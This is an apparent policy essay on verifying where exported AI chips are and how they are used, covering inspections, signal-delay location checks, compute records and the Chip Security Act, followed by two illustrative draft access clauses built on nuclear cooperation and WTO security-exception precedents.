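This arithmetic holds only if inspectors can tell a real chip from a fake. If the alleged Super Micro dummies had filled all 100 gaps, inspectors who only read the stickers would have had no chance of finding a gap. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and looking for signs of tampering. An inspector can get stronger proof through attestation, in which a running chip identifies itself with a secret key built into it.

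The operator also must not know which chips the inspectors will choose, and must have little time to prepare. This is why nuclear safeguards inspectors can make some visits at short notice.

A cheaper method, suggested by Avellar and Grunewald, is to give owners 24 to 48 hours to ship randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office, which would check and return them. Owners would struggle to deliver a chip in time if it were secretly in China. Data centres already replace broken chips, at a rate of about 0.45 percent a year in one group of 1,056, so a few more removals should not disrupt them much. Inspectors could also direct staff around a site by live video and ask them to hold up a code, although AI-generated video makes this less trustworthy than a visit.

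Even a perfect count only shows that the chips are where they should be. All 10,000 could be present and genuine but training a model for a customer who is not supposed to have access. If Megaspeed rented its chips to Chinese companies without moving them, a count would not have detected it.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also help prove its location. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in four milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than about 600 km away, because light covers about 300 km in a millisecond and the signal has to travel both ways. The chip therefore cannot be in mainland China, which is roughly 2,000 km away.

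A slow reply proves much less, since a busy network or an indirect cable can delay a signal from a nearby chip. Avellar and Grunewald warn that operators can manipulate the delay, and that anyone who controls a landmark server can falsify its measurements. They recommend more servers near high-risk countries and a register of where each chip should be. The method also doesn't work while a chip is in a warehouse or on a ship, so it would not have located Megaspeed's boxed equipment.

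According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the Washington research centre CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best. This is too coarse to identify a building but enough to distinguish Malaysia from China.

Researchers have built a rudimentary version for H100s, and Nvidia now has a commercial tool, Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a program that customers install on their servers and that sends data about the chips to a service run by Nvidia. It also supports attestation on the two newest generations of chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use the tool. It said Fleet Intelligence already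 covered more than 100,000 chips in data centres.

That number measures how widely customers use the tool, not whether it catches smugglers. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse. A smuggler would presumably not run the program, so the useful sign would be a registered chip that stops reporting. Somebody would then have to find out whether the chip had been stolen or had broken down.

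### Tamper-evident hardware

Attestation and location checks fail if someone extracts a chip's secret key and uses it in another machine. Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to open or alter, and tamper-evident hardware shows when someone has done so.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a protected processor to each AI chip. The processor would guard the key and could confirm the chip's location much more reliably than existing chips can. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a strong version might make location checks unnecessary, because a government could trust the processor to enforce rules wherever the chip was.

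Such hardware is further off than location checks. H100s seem to have some protection against being returned to older, weaker internal software, but according to the same work, it is probably not secure enough and new chips might be needed. Ansari likewise says that location software is feasible in the near term, but that strongly tamper-resistant versions need more research. Millions of chips without this protection will still be in use when better ones arrive.

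### Records of customers and workloads

To detect rental to an excluded customer, a supplier needs to know who is using the chips and how much computing they receive. Avellar and Grunewald recommend stricter know-your-customer checks for high-risk buyers. The seller would check the buyer's owners, directors and data centres against official blacklists and company records. Checking whether the order suited the business might have prompted questions about a new company that wanted $2 billion of chips. These checks mainly work before a sale, and a careful front company can pass them.

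After the sale, the provider's records become more useful. An auditor can estimate a customer's computing by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed they actually reached and the seconds they ran. For 10,000 H100s running for 30 days at 40 percent of a peak of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, this gives:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 10²⁵ calculations

If the operator's records account for much less than this, the auditor can ask what the chips were doing. As with nuclear material, measurement error can hide a diversion. A 5 percent error could hide 5 × 10²³ unrecorded calculations a month, so in six months an operator could hide about as much computing as it took to train DeepSeek-V3. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share warnings, as banks do about fraud, to catch customers who divide their work among several providers.

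Records can be false, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes equipment that could check them. Power meters and other sensors would estimate how much computing a data centre had done in total. Physically secured chips would repeat parts of the declared work to check whether the results match. Devices inspected by both sides could also intercept data passing between chips and check it for differences from the declared use. Operators could add such equipment to existing data centres.

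### The US bill on chip location

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require checks on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. Although the bill was not yet law, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders cleared it in early December for inclusion in the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century.

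The committee's version of the bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The department largely gets to choose the mechanism. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the options include "periodic" on-site audits, which need not be unannounced, and that the deadlines are too long. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill does not require companies to install location tracking or a remote off-switch, and that the commerce secretary could waive some requirements to protect American competitiveness.

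In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but less than three weeks later it decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

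The Senate has passed a separate bill that relies on informants. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that a whistleblower could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected. If company insiders are helping smugglers, their colleagues may notice before any instrument detects the diversion.

### Objections to the safeguards

Data centre owners may not want to reveal where their equipment is or what their customers do with it. A protected chip could address the location concern by proving that it is inside a permitted area without giving its position, and by delaying its replies so that its location can't be measured as precisely. Workload records are more sensitive, because they may reveal a company's research plans or how it trains its models. Equipment that reports only whether the declarations are accurate would help, but both sides would first have to trust it.

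Foreign governments have a stronger objection to supplier control. Fleet Intelligence sends information about a customer's chips to an American company for use in US government audits. If the tool later gained the ability to disable chips, the US government could shut down those used by another country's hospitals. The bill's supporters can reply that it doesn't require this ability, but a recipient would want a promise that nobody will add it. A neutral body could run some of the landmark servers and receive returned chips, since a government might well refuse to send its hospitals' processors to the US embassy.

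Location checks look inexpensive. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of less than $1 million to develop the software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. Ansari cites a much lower figure from the same researchers, under $1 million in total over several years. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 44 servers at the price in the Earthmade indictment. Inspections need more staff, and BIS already struggles with a small budget and outdated technology.

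Chipmakers also fear losing exports if buyers object to being tracked. Three security companies that develop the location technology told Congress that better verification would instead increase sales and speed up export approvals, according to an NBC report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The companies acknowledged that they would benefit, but their argument is plausible because an honest Malaysian data centre could use location records to show that it had not resold its chips.

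### What suppliers can catch in time

| Route | Best chance of detection | What the supplier can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Resale of chips | Random inspections, or a chip that fails to report its location | Stop further sales, but probably not recover the chips |
| Rental through an intermediary | Customer checks before the sale and computing records during the work | End the service before a long training run finishes |
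| Theft of weights | Access logs and limits on outgoing data during the copying | Interrupt the transfer, but not recover a completed copy |
| Mass querying | Links between accounts during the campaign | Close the accounts, but not recover the answers |

Providers have the best chance to act in time when they rent out computing power, because training a large model takes weeks or months and they can cut the customer off before it finishes. They can also detect mass querying of a model while it is happening, but the rival keeps the answers it has already collected and can open new accounts to replace the closed ones.

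A supplier can realistically hope to limit the losses from resale. Once chips are in use, regular location reports could cut the delay in detecting resale from years to days, which would let a government stop the next shipment. Chips already resold would remain useful to whoever has them until they wear out or become obsolete.

Theft of model weights leaves the least time to respond, and detecting it afterwards helps mainly to identify the thief and prepare defences. If a developer has published the weights itself, none of these safeguards can recover them.

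## How could an access clause be written so that it does not protect misuse?

Suppliers often learn of misuse or diversion only after it has started. An access clause therefore has to specify who may stop the service, on what evidence and for how long. The two drafts below are illustrations; no government or company has proposed them.

Clause A copies the "inalienable right" wording of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT):

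> Nothing in this agreement shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right of every party to develop, acquire and use artificial intelligence for peaceful purposes without discrimination. The parties shall facilitate the fullest possible exchange of models, chips and knowledge for those purposes.

Clause B grants access only while the recipient meets listed duties:

> Each supplier state shall ensure that recipients in the other member states get access on these terms:
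>
> 1. *Supply.* The annex lists the hosted models, rented computing power and chips that the supplier will provide, with the amount and duration of each.
> 2. *Purposes.* Recipients may use them for the purposes in the annex. They may not break into systems without the owner's permission, build weapons or help anyone else do so.
> 3. *Proof.* A recipient must prove who its users are and what authority they have. A supplier that refuses or suspends access must prove a ground for doing so.
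> 4. *Verification.* Recipients keep records of use, and open their records and sites to independent inspectors.
> 5. *Onward transfer.* Nobody else may use the access without the supplier's written consent.
> 6. *Suspension.* A supplier may suspend access only for a serious breach of paragraphs 2 to 5, or for an immediate danger that the supplier did not create, and only as far as the problem requires.
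> 7. *Notice.* The supplier gives 30 days' notice and explains in writing why it is suspending access and what would end the suspension.
> 8. *Emergencies.* If waiting would probably cause serious harm, the supplier may act at once and give reasons within 36 hours. The suspension lapses after ten days unless the review panel confirms it.
> 9. *Review.* A panel of three independent members with security clearance, none from the states in dispute, hears both sides. Both governments must carry out the panel's decision.
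> 10. *Restoration.* The supplier restores access within two days once a suspension lapses, the panel overturns it or the recipient remedies the breach.
> 11. *Withdrawal and return.* A member may leave on 12 months' notice. When it leaves, or when the panel confirms that a recipient diverted chips, the member's government must return or disable the chips. Paragraphs 2 to 5 apply to anything it still holds.

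The numbers of days are guesses. States make the promise in Clause B because a company cannot bind its government. Most of the terms have precedents, and the two most useful come from American nuclear law and world trade rules.

### What the United States requires of nuclear partners

Before the United States exports reactors or reactor fuel, section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act requires an agreement with the other country. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, sets nine conditions:

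- safeguards stay on everything supplied, and on nuclear material made with it, for as long as the partner has it, even if the agreement ends;
- a partner without nuclear weapons keeps IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, as a condition of continued supply;
- the partner uses nothing supplied for nuclear explosives, research on them or any other military purpose;
- the United States may demand the return of supplied material and equipment, and of nuclear material made with them, if the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement;
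- the partner passes nothing to unauthorised people, or out of its own control, without American consent;
- it guards the material adequately;
- it does not enrich or reprocess the material without prior American approval;
- it stores plutonium, uranium-233 and highly enriched uranium only where the United States has agreed in advance;
- the same conditions cover any plant or material that the partner produces with sensitive technology from the United States.

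The right of return has only two triggers, so a partner that breaks its safeguards agreement without ending it can keep its reactor, though section 129 of the act requires the United States to stop further exports. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a primer for the US Congress, lists the grounds for stopping exports, which include a material breach of the cooperation agreement and helping another state to get a bomb. The president decides whether a breach has happened. He can waive the cut-off if he finds that stopping exports would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or security, and the waiver takes effect after 60 days unless Congress passes a resolution against it.

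A partner that meets all nine conditions still has no right to supplies. Kerr and Nikitin stress that these agreements authorise cooperation but "do not guarantee" it, and each export needs its own licence or other authorisation. For example, Congress approved an agreement with China in 1985 but banned licences until the president certified that China would use the goods peacefully. Congress also suspended cooperation after the Tiananmen Square crackdown. The agreement took practical effect in March 1998, more than 12 years after its approval.

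### Who judges a security emergency?

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the main treaty on trade in goods, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers it. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints GATT's Article XXI, which lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, even if the action breaks its trade promises. The action must relate to nuclear material or military supplies, or come during a war or "other emergency in international relations". Members may also withhold information for security reasons and carry out their duties under the UN Charter.

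If the words "which it considers" apply to the whole sentence, a member can end any trade dispute by mentioning its security. No WTO panel had to decide whether they do until Ukraine complained about Russia. From January 2016, Russia required Ukrainian goods travelling to Kazakhstan by road or rail to enter from Belarus, with special seals and registration cards, and it banned some goods from crossing at all. Russia argued that the panel had no power to hear the case because only Russia could judge its own security. It did not argue that the measures complied with the trade rules. The United States has consistently read the exception the same way as Russia, according to the Canadian Bar Association, but Canada told the panel that a state must at least act in good faith.

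The panel concluded that the exception is "not totally 'self-judging'" (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2019). The panel decides for itself, as a question of fact, whether a war or an emergency exists. The state chooses which security interests to protect, but it must do so in good faith and describe them well enough to show that they are genuine. The state also judges what action is necessary, as long as the action could plausibly protect those interests.

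Russia won anyway because the panel found that its relations with Ukraine had been in a state of emergency since 2014 and that the transit rules were plausibly connected to that emergency. The panel declined to assign responsibility for the emergency, so Russia benefited from a crisis that the UN General Assembly had condemned it for. Clause B therefore does not let a supplier rely on a danger it created.

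Russia might not have won under a stricter test. In *Separating the political from the economic*, Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021) found obvious economic motives for the restrictions, which made them doubt Russia's good faith. They think it is unclear whether a panel would demand more of a state whose emergency was further from war. In 2020, a panel rejected part of Saudi Arabia's security defence because it found no plausible connection between the country's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster and its quarrel with Qatar.

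The ruling also took 933 days. According to the WTO panel's report, *Russia* (2019), Ukraine complained on 14 September 2016, and the report came out on 5 April 2019. By comparison, the US suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted 18 days.

### How the conditions work

Like a section 123 agreement, Clause B states the nature, scope and duration of cooperation, but it also adds a duty to supply. It excludes model weights because a supplier cannot suspend access to a copy it no longer controls. The annex would have to describe performance instead of naming a model, since developers replace models every few months. For example, it could promise foreign utilities a model that finds as many flaws on an agreed test as the model the supplier offers utilities in its own country.

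The paragraph on purposes follows the Chemical Weapons Convention, which classifies a chemical by its owner's intended use. Section 123 forbids every military use, and the same rule for AI would exclude an army hospital that uses it to read X-rays. Clause B forbids particular conduct instead, so the hospital could qualify, and using a new method of breaking into computers would still be a breach even if nobody had thought of the method when the states signed.

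Clause B divides the burden of proof according to who has the evidence. In the transit case, Ukraine argued that a state relying on the security exception must prove that the exception applies. The same rule makes sense for a supplier that cuts off a recipient's access, because the supplier has the logs. The recipient must prove who its staff are and which systems they may test, because it has that information.

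Verification continues for as long as the recipient holds anything supplied, as in the first condition of section 123. The American legal test for approving certain reprocessing plants is also useful for deciding how often to inspect. Before approving a plant, officials must give most weight to whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the partner could turn the material into a bomb. A monthly count of chips might meet that test, because training a large model takes months, but if a hosted model can write an exploit in an afternoon, somebody has to check requests as they arrive.

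The ban on onward transfer also comes from section 123, but a supplier can consent to transfers in advance so that the recipient need not apply each time. In 1988 the United States gave Japan 30 years' advance consent to send used fuel to Europe for reprocessing. The water utility from the earlier example could also get advance consent to share its access with two named maintenance contractors. Lending its login to anyone else would be a breach.

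Clause B models its list of grounds for suspension on Section 129, but takes the final decision away from the supplier's president. It also requires the narrowest measure that would work, so an engineer who committed misconduct would normally lose their account while the rest of the country stayed connected. A supplier could not suspend a recipient merely because of the country it came from. American nuclear law allows this kind of ban, since it forbids nuclear exports to states that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless the president grants a waiver.

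The WTO's agreement on services is a modest precedent for requiring notice. It repeats the GATT security exception but adds that members must inform a council "to the fullest extent possible" when they take or end security measures. The agreement probably covers hosted models better than GATT does, because the customer receives a service. Clause B adds deadlines and states what the recipient must do to regain access.

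The only precedent for emergency action followed by review is a draft treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is an online companion to a book about the danger of superintelligence. It would let the head of an international agency tighten some limits on AI immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's council approved it. The council would try to reach consensus for 24 hours and then vote. In a dispute, a member would have 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to answer it. These deadlines look demanding, and even the longest is far shorter than the time the transit case took.

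The paragraph on restoration covers what happens after the supplier loses the case or the problem is over. In the same draft treaty, a state that uses force against a dangerous AI project must announce the conditions under which it will stop, and stop once they are met. Without a similar duty on the supplier, a recipient could win its case and still wait for access, as foreign defenders waited for Mythos 5 after the US controls of June 2026 ended.

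A state can leave the NPT on three months' notice and keep everything it has received. Clause B copies the draft treaty's 12-month notice period and its rule that a departing state must give up or disable large groups of chips under supervision. It also requires chips to be returned after a confirmed diversion. Section 129 requires the United States only to stop further exports after a comparable breach by a nuclear partner.

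### Four cases

| Case | Clause A | Clause B |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign water utility wants a model that finds flaws | It may ask, but nobody has to supply the model | It gets the listed service once it proves its authority over the pumps |
| A state laboratory uses a licensed model to attack | It can describe the work as peaceful research | The supplier suspends it at once, and the panel reviews the decision |
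| A data centre rents its chips to a barred company | No term forbids this | The supplier stops deliveries, and the government must return or disable the chips |
| A supplier cuts access to gain political leverage | The recipient can allege discrimination but has nowhere to prove it | The panel finds no valid ground, and access returns |

The utility does better under Clause B, but only if its country is a member and the annex covers its work. It also has to keep records and receive inspectors, which a town with two engineers may not manage. If one of the engineers attacks a neighbour's waterworks, the supplier closes that engineer's account, and the utility keeps the rest of its access if it investigates honestly.

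Governments could still punish the state laboratory under Clause A. Iran's experience suggests that they will punish a violator whatever the treaty calls its rights. But Clause A does not define "peaceful" or provide for inspection, so the laboratory could spend months arguing that it was only testing defences. Under Clause B, breaking into a system without permission is a breach regardless of how the laboratory describes it.

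A laboratory could still get round Clause B by buying the same pump controllers that a neighbouring country uses and asking the model to attack them. It would have permission because it owns the equipment, and its records would be accurate, but the exploit would also work on the neighbour's pumps. The supplier could suspend the laboratory after an attack, if anyone traced it, but could not take the exploit back. To prevent this, the annex would have to exclude exploits for widely used industrial equipment, which would also deny them to honest engineers.

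As a technical addition, *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that developers design a state's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) to refuse any instruction that breaks a chosen treaty. The agent would refuse before any harm occurred, whereas a review panel can act only afterward. This would help if the laboratory openly ordered a break-in, but not in the controller example, where the request breaks no term that the agent could apply. The proposal also depends on agents interpreting treaties reliably, and it remains uncertain whether they can.

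The rule on onward transfer is hard to enforce against the data centre. Its rental contract breaches the rule, but the supplier may not discover this for a year or more, and somebody then has to disconnect the chips. A cooperative government can send officials to do this, but one that arranged the rental will not, and the supplier can do little except refuse the next shipment. Disconnecting the chips could also stop a hospital's software from running.

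Such a government might give notice that it is leaving. At the speed assumed earlier, 757 H100s could perform the calculations needed to train three models the size of DeepSeek-V3 during the 12-month notice period. The supplier must therefore be able to keep a suspension in force throughout that period.

In the fourth case, a supplier that wants a trade concession will report a security concern as a pretext. The transit ruling shows how easily such a claim can succeed when it is weakly tested. Clause B requires proof of a listed ground, which is a stricter test than plausibility. But a supplier could still slow the service down, blame a shortage or leave next year's model out of the annex. It could also declare one ten-day emergency after another, so the clause should forbid a second suspension on the same facts.

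A powerful supplier might ignore the panel. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium fell under the security exception. The United States refused to accept the rulings and appealed to a body that had lacked enough members to hear cases since 2019, so the rulings never became binding. Other members could threaten to withdraw the benefits they give a supplier that ignored a ruling, but a poor country that depends on that supplier for AI has little to withdraw.

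### Suspension before review

Suppliers argue that no review can keep up with a fast-moving attack. An intruder may need only minutes, so even ten days of hearings would be too slow if the supplier had to keep providing the service in the meantime. The best evidence may also be secret, because showing a panel how officials discovered an attack could expose an informant, and describing a jailbreak could help others repeat it. GATT lets members withhold such information.

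Recipients reply that access is not guaranteed if the supplier judges whether the conditions have been met. Under section 129, the president decides both whether a partner has broken the terms and whether to forgive the breach. A hospital cannot plan around access that can end when an official loses confidence in the hospital's government. Officials who wrongly cut off a foreign hospital also suffer none of the harm, so they have little reason to look for a narrower measure.

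The suppliers' argument holds mainly for the first hours, before a proper hearing is possible, and the recipients' argument holds mainly for the weeks after that. An immediate suspension with a time limit meets each side's main need, because suppliers can act at once and recipients are not cut off indefinitely.

How long a supplier can justify interrupting access depends on how much the recipient loses each day. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a user is about to cause 1,000 units of harm. Stopping the user avoids an expected loss of 50 units. If the recipient loses 2 units for each day without access, the supplier can justify an interruption of up to 25 days. If the recipient is a hospital that loses 20 units a day, the supplier can justify only two and a half days on the same suspicion. A single limit of ten days is therefore too long for some recipients, and the panel should be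 able to hear a hospital's case first.

The clause must also specify what happens if the panel does nothing. Under Clause B the suspension lapses, so the supplier has a reason to produce its evidence quickly rather than delay. Even a good default can fail if officials may extend the deadline. In the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, a state may start certain training runs if the agency has not answered within 30 days, but the agency can extend that deadline any number of times. A state can appeal only if the delay becomes excessive.

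Security officials reasonably object that, under this default, a supplier with good but secret evidence might let the suspension lapse rather than show the evidence to three foreigners. Access would then resume despite the danger. To avoid this, the panel could accept a summary or let one trusted member see the original. The recipient would have to answer accusations it had not fully read, which is unfair but probably better than no hearing.

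The agreement could also require a supplier that loses a dispute over suspending access to pay for the days of lost access. To avoid discouraging officials from acting in a real emergency, it could limit payment to cases where they had no reasonable evidence for the suspension at the time.

The compromise still favours suppliers, because they can always stop the service first and the recipient has to hope that they obey the ruling afterwards. But it would be a large improvement on an order with no end date. The United States may be the hardest supplier to persuade, because it has long held that nobody else may review its security decisions.

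### Sharing the benefits instead of the model

A supplier could avoid many of these problems by promising to provide results from the model instead of access to it. A third clause might require the supplier to deliver tested fixes for the software that runs hospitals, power stations and waterworks, within 30 days of a request and at a price that excludes the cost of developing the model.

The price rule comes from Article V of the NPT, which promised the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions without handing over the explosives. Under the treaty text from UNODA, states without nuclear weapons could obtain these benefits through an international body in which they had adequate representation. A similar body for AI could let recipients help decide which diseases and software to work on first.

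Article V is better evidence for how to word an access clause than for how one would work in practice, because, as Sokolski notes, no state ever asked for a peaceful explosion. Recipients would probably ask for software repairs, though, because these are plainly useful.

This third clause protects well against misuse by the laboratory and the data centre, since neither receives a model or chips. The utility gets its repair, but it may first have to show a foreign company how its pumps work, and anyone who can repair the software also learns where to attack it. An inspected facility that the supplier cannot enter alone would reduce this risk. For scientists, a list of deliverables would also be a poor replacement for using the model, because a researcher often doesn't know which result to ask for until several experiments have failed.

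Political leverage also remains a problem, because a supplier can refuse the next repair as easily as it can close an account. A recipient that never learns to do the work becomes more dependent each year. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that states behind in AI may doubt any promise to share benefits, because the leading state could break it without much risk once it was far enough ahead. The paper suggests that agents built to follow the treaty could make such a promise nearly irrevocable. That seems optimistic while the supplier owns the computers the agents run on.

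States could combine the two approaches by promising repairs and medicines to everyone and offering models only under Clause B. If a government's laboratory launched an attack, its access to models would end, but the country's hospitals would still receive repairs. The supplier would have to check that each repair would not reveal a flaw that others had not yet fixed. It would also have to follow the same rules on notice and review before withholding a repair.
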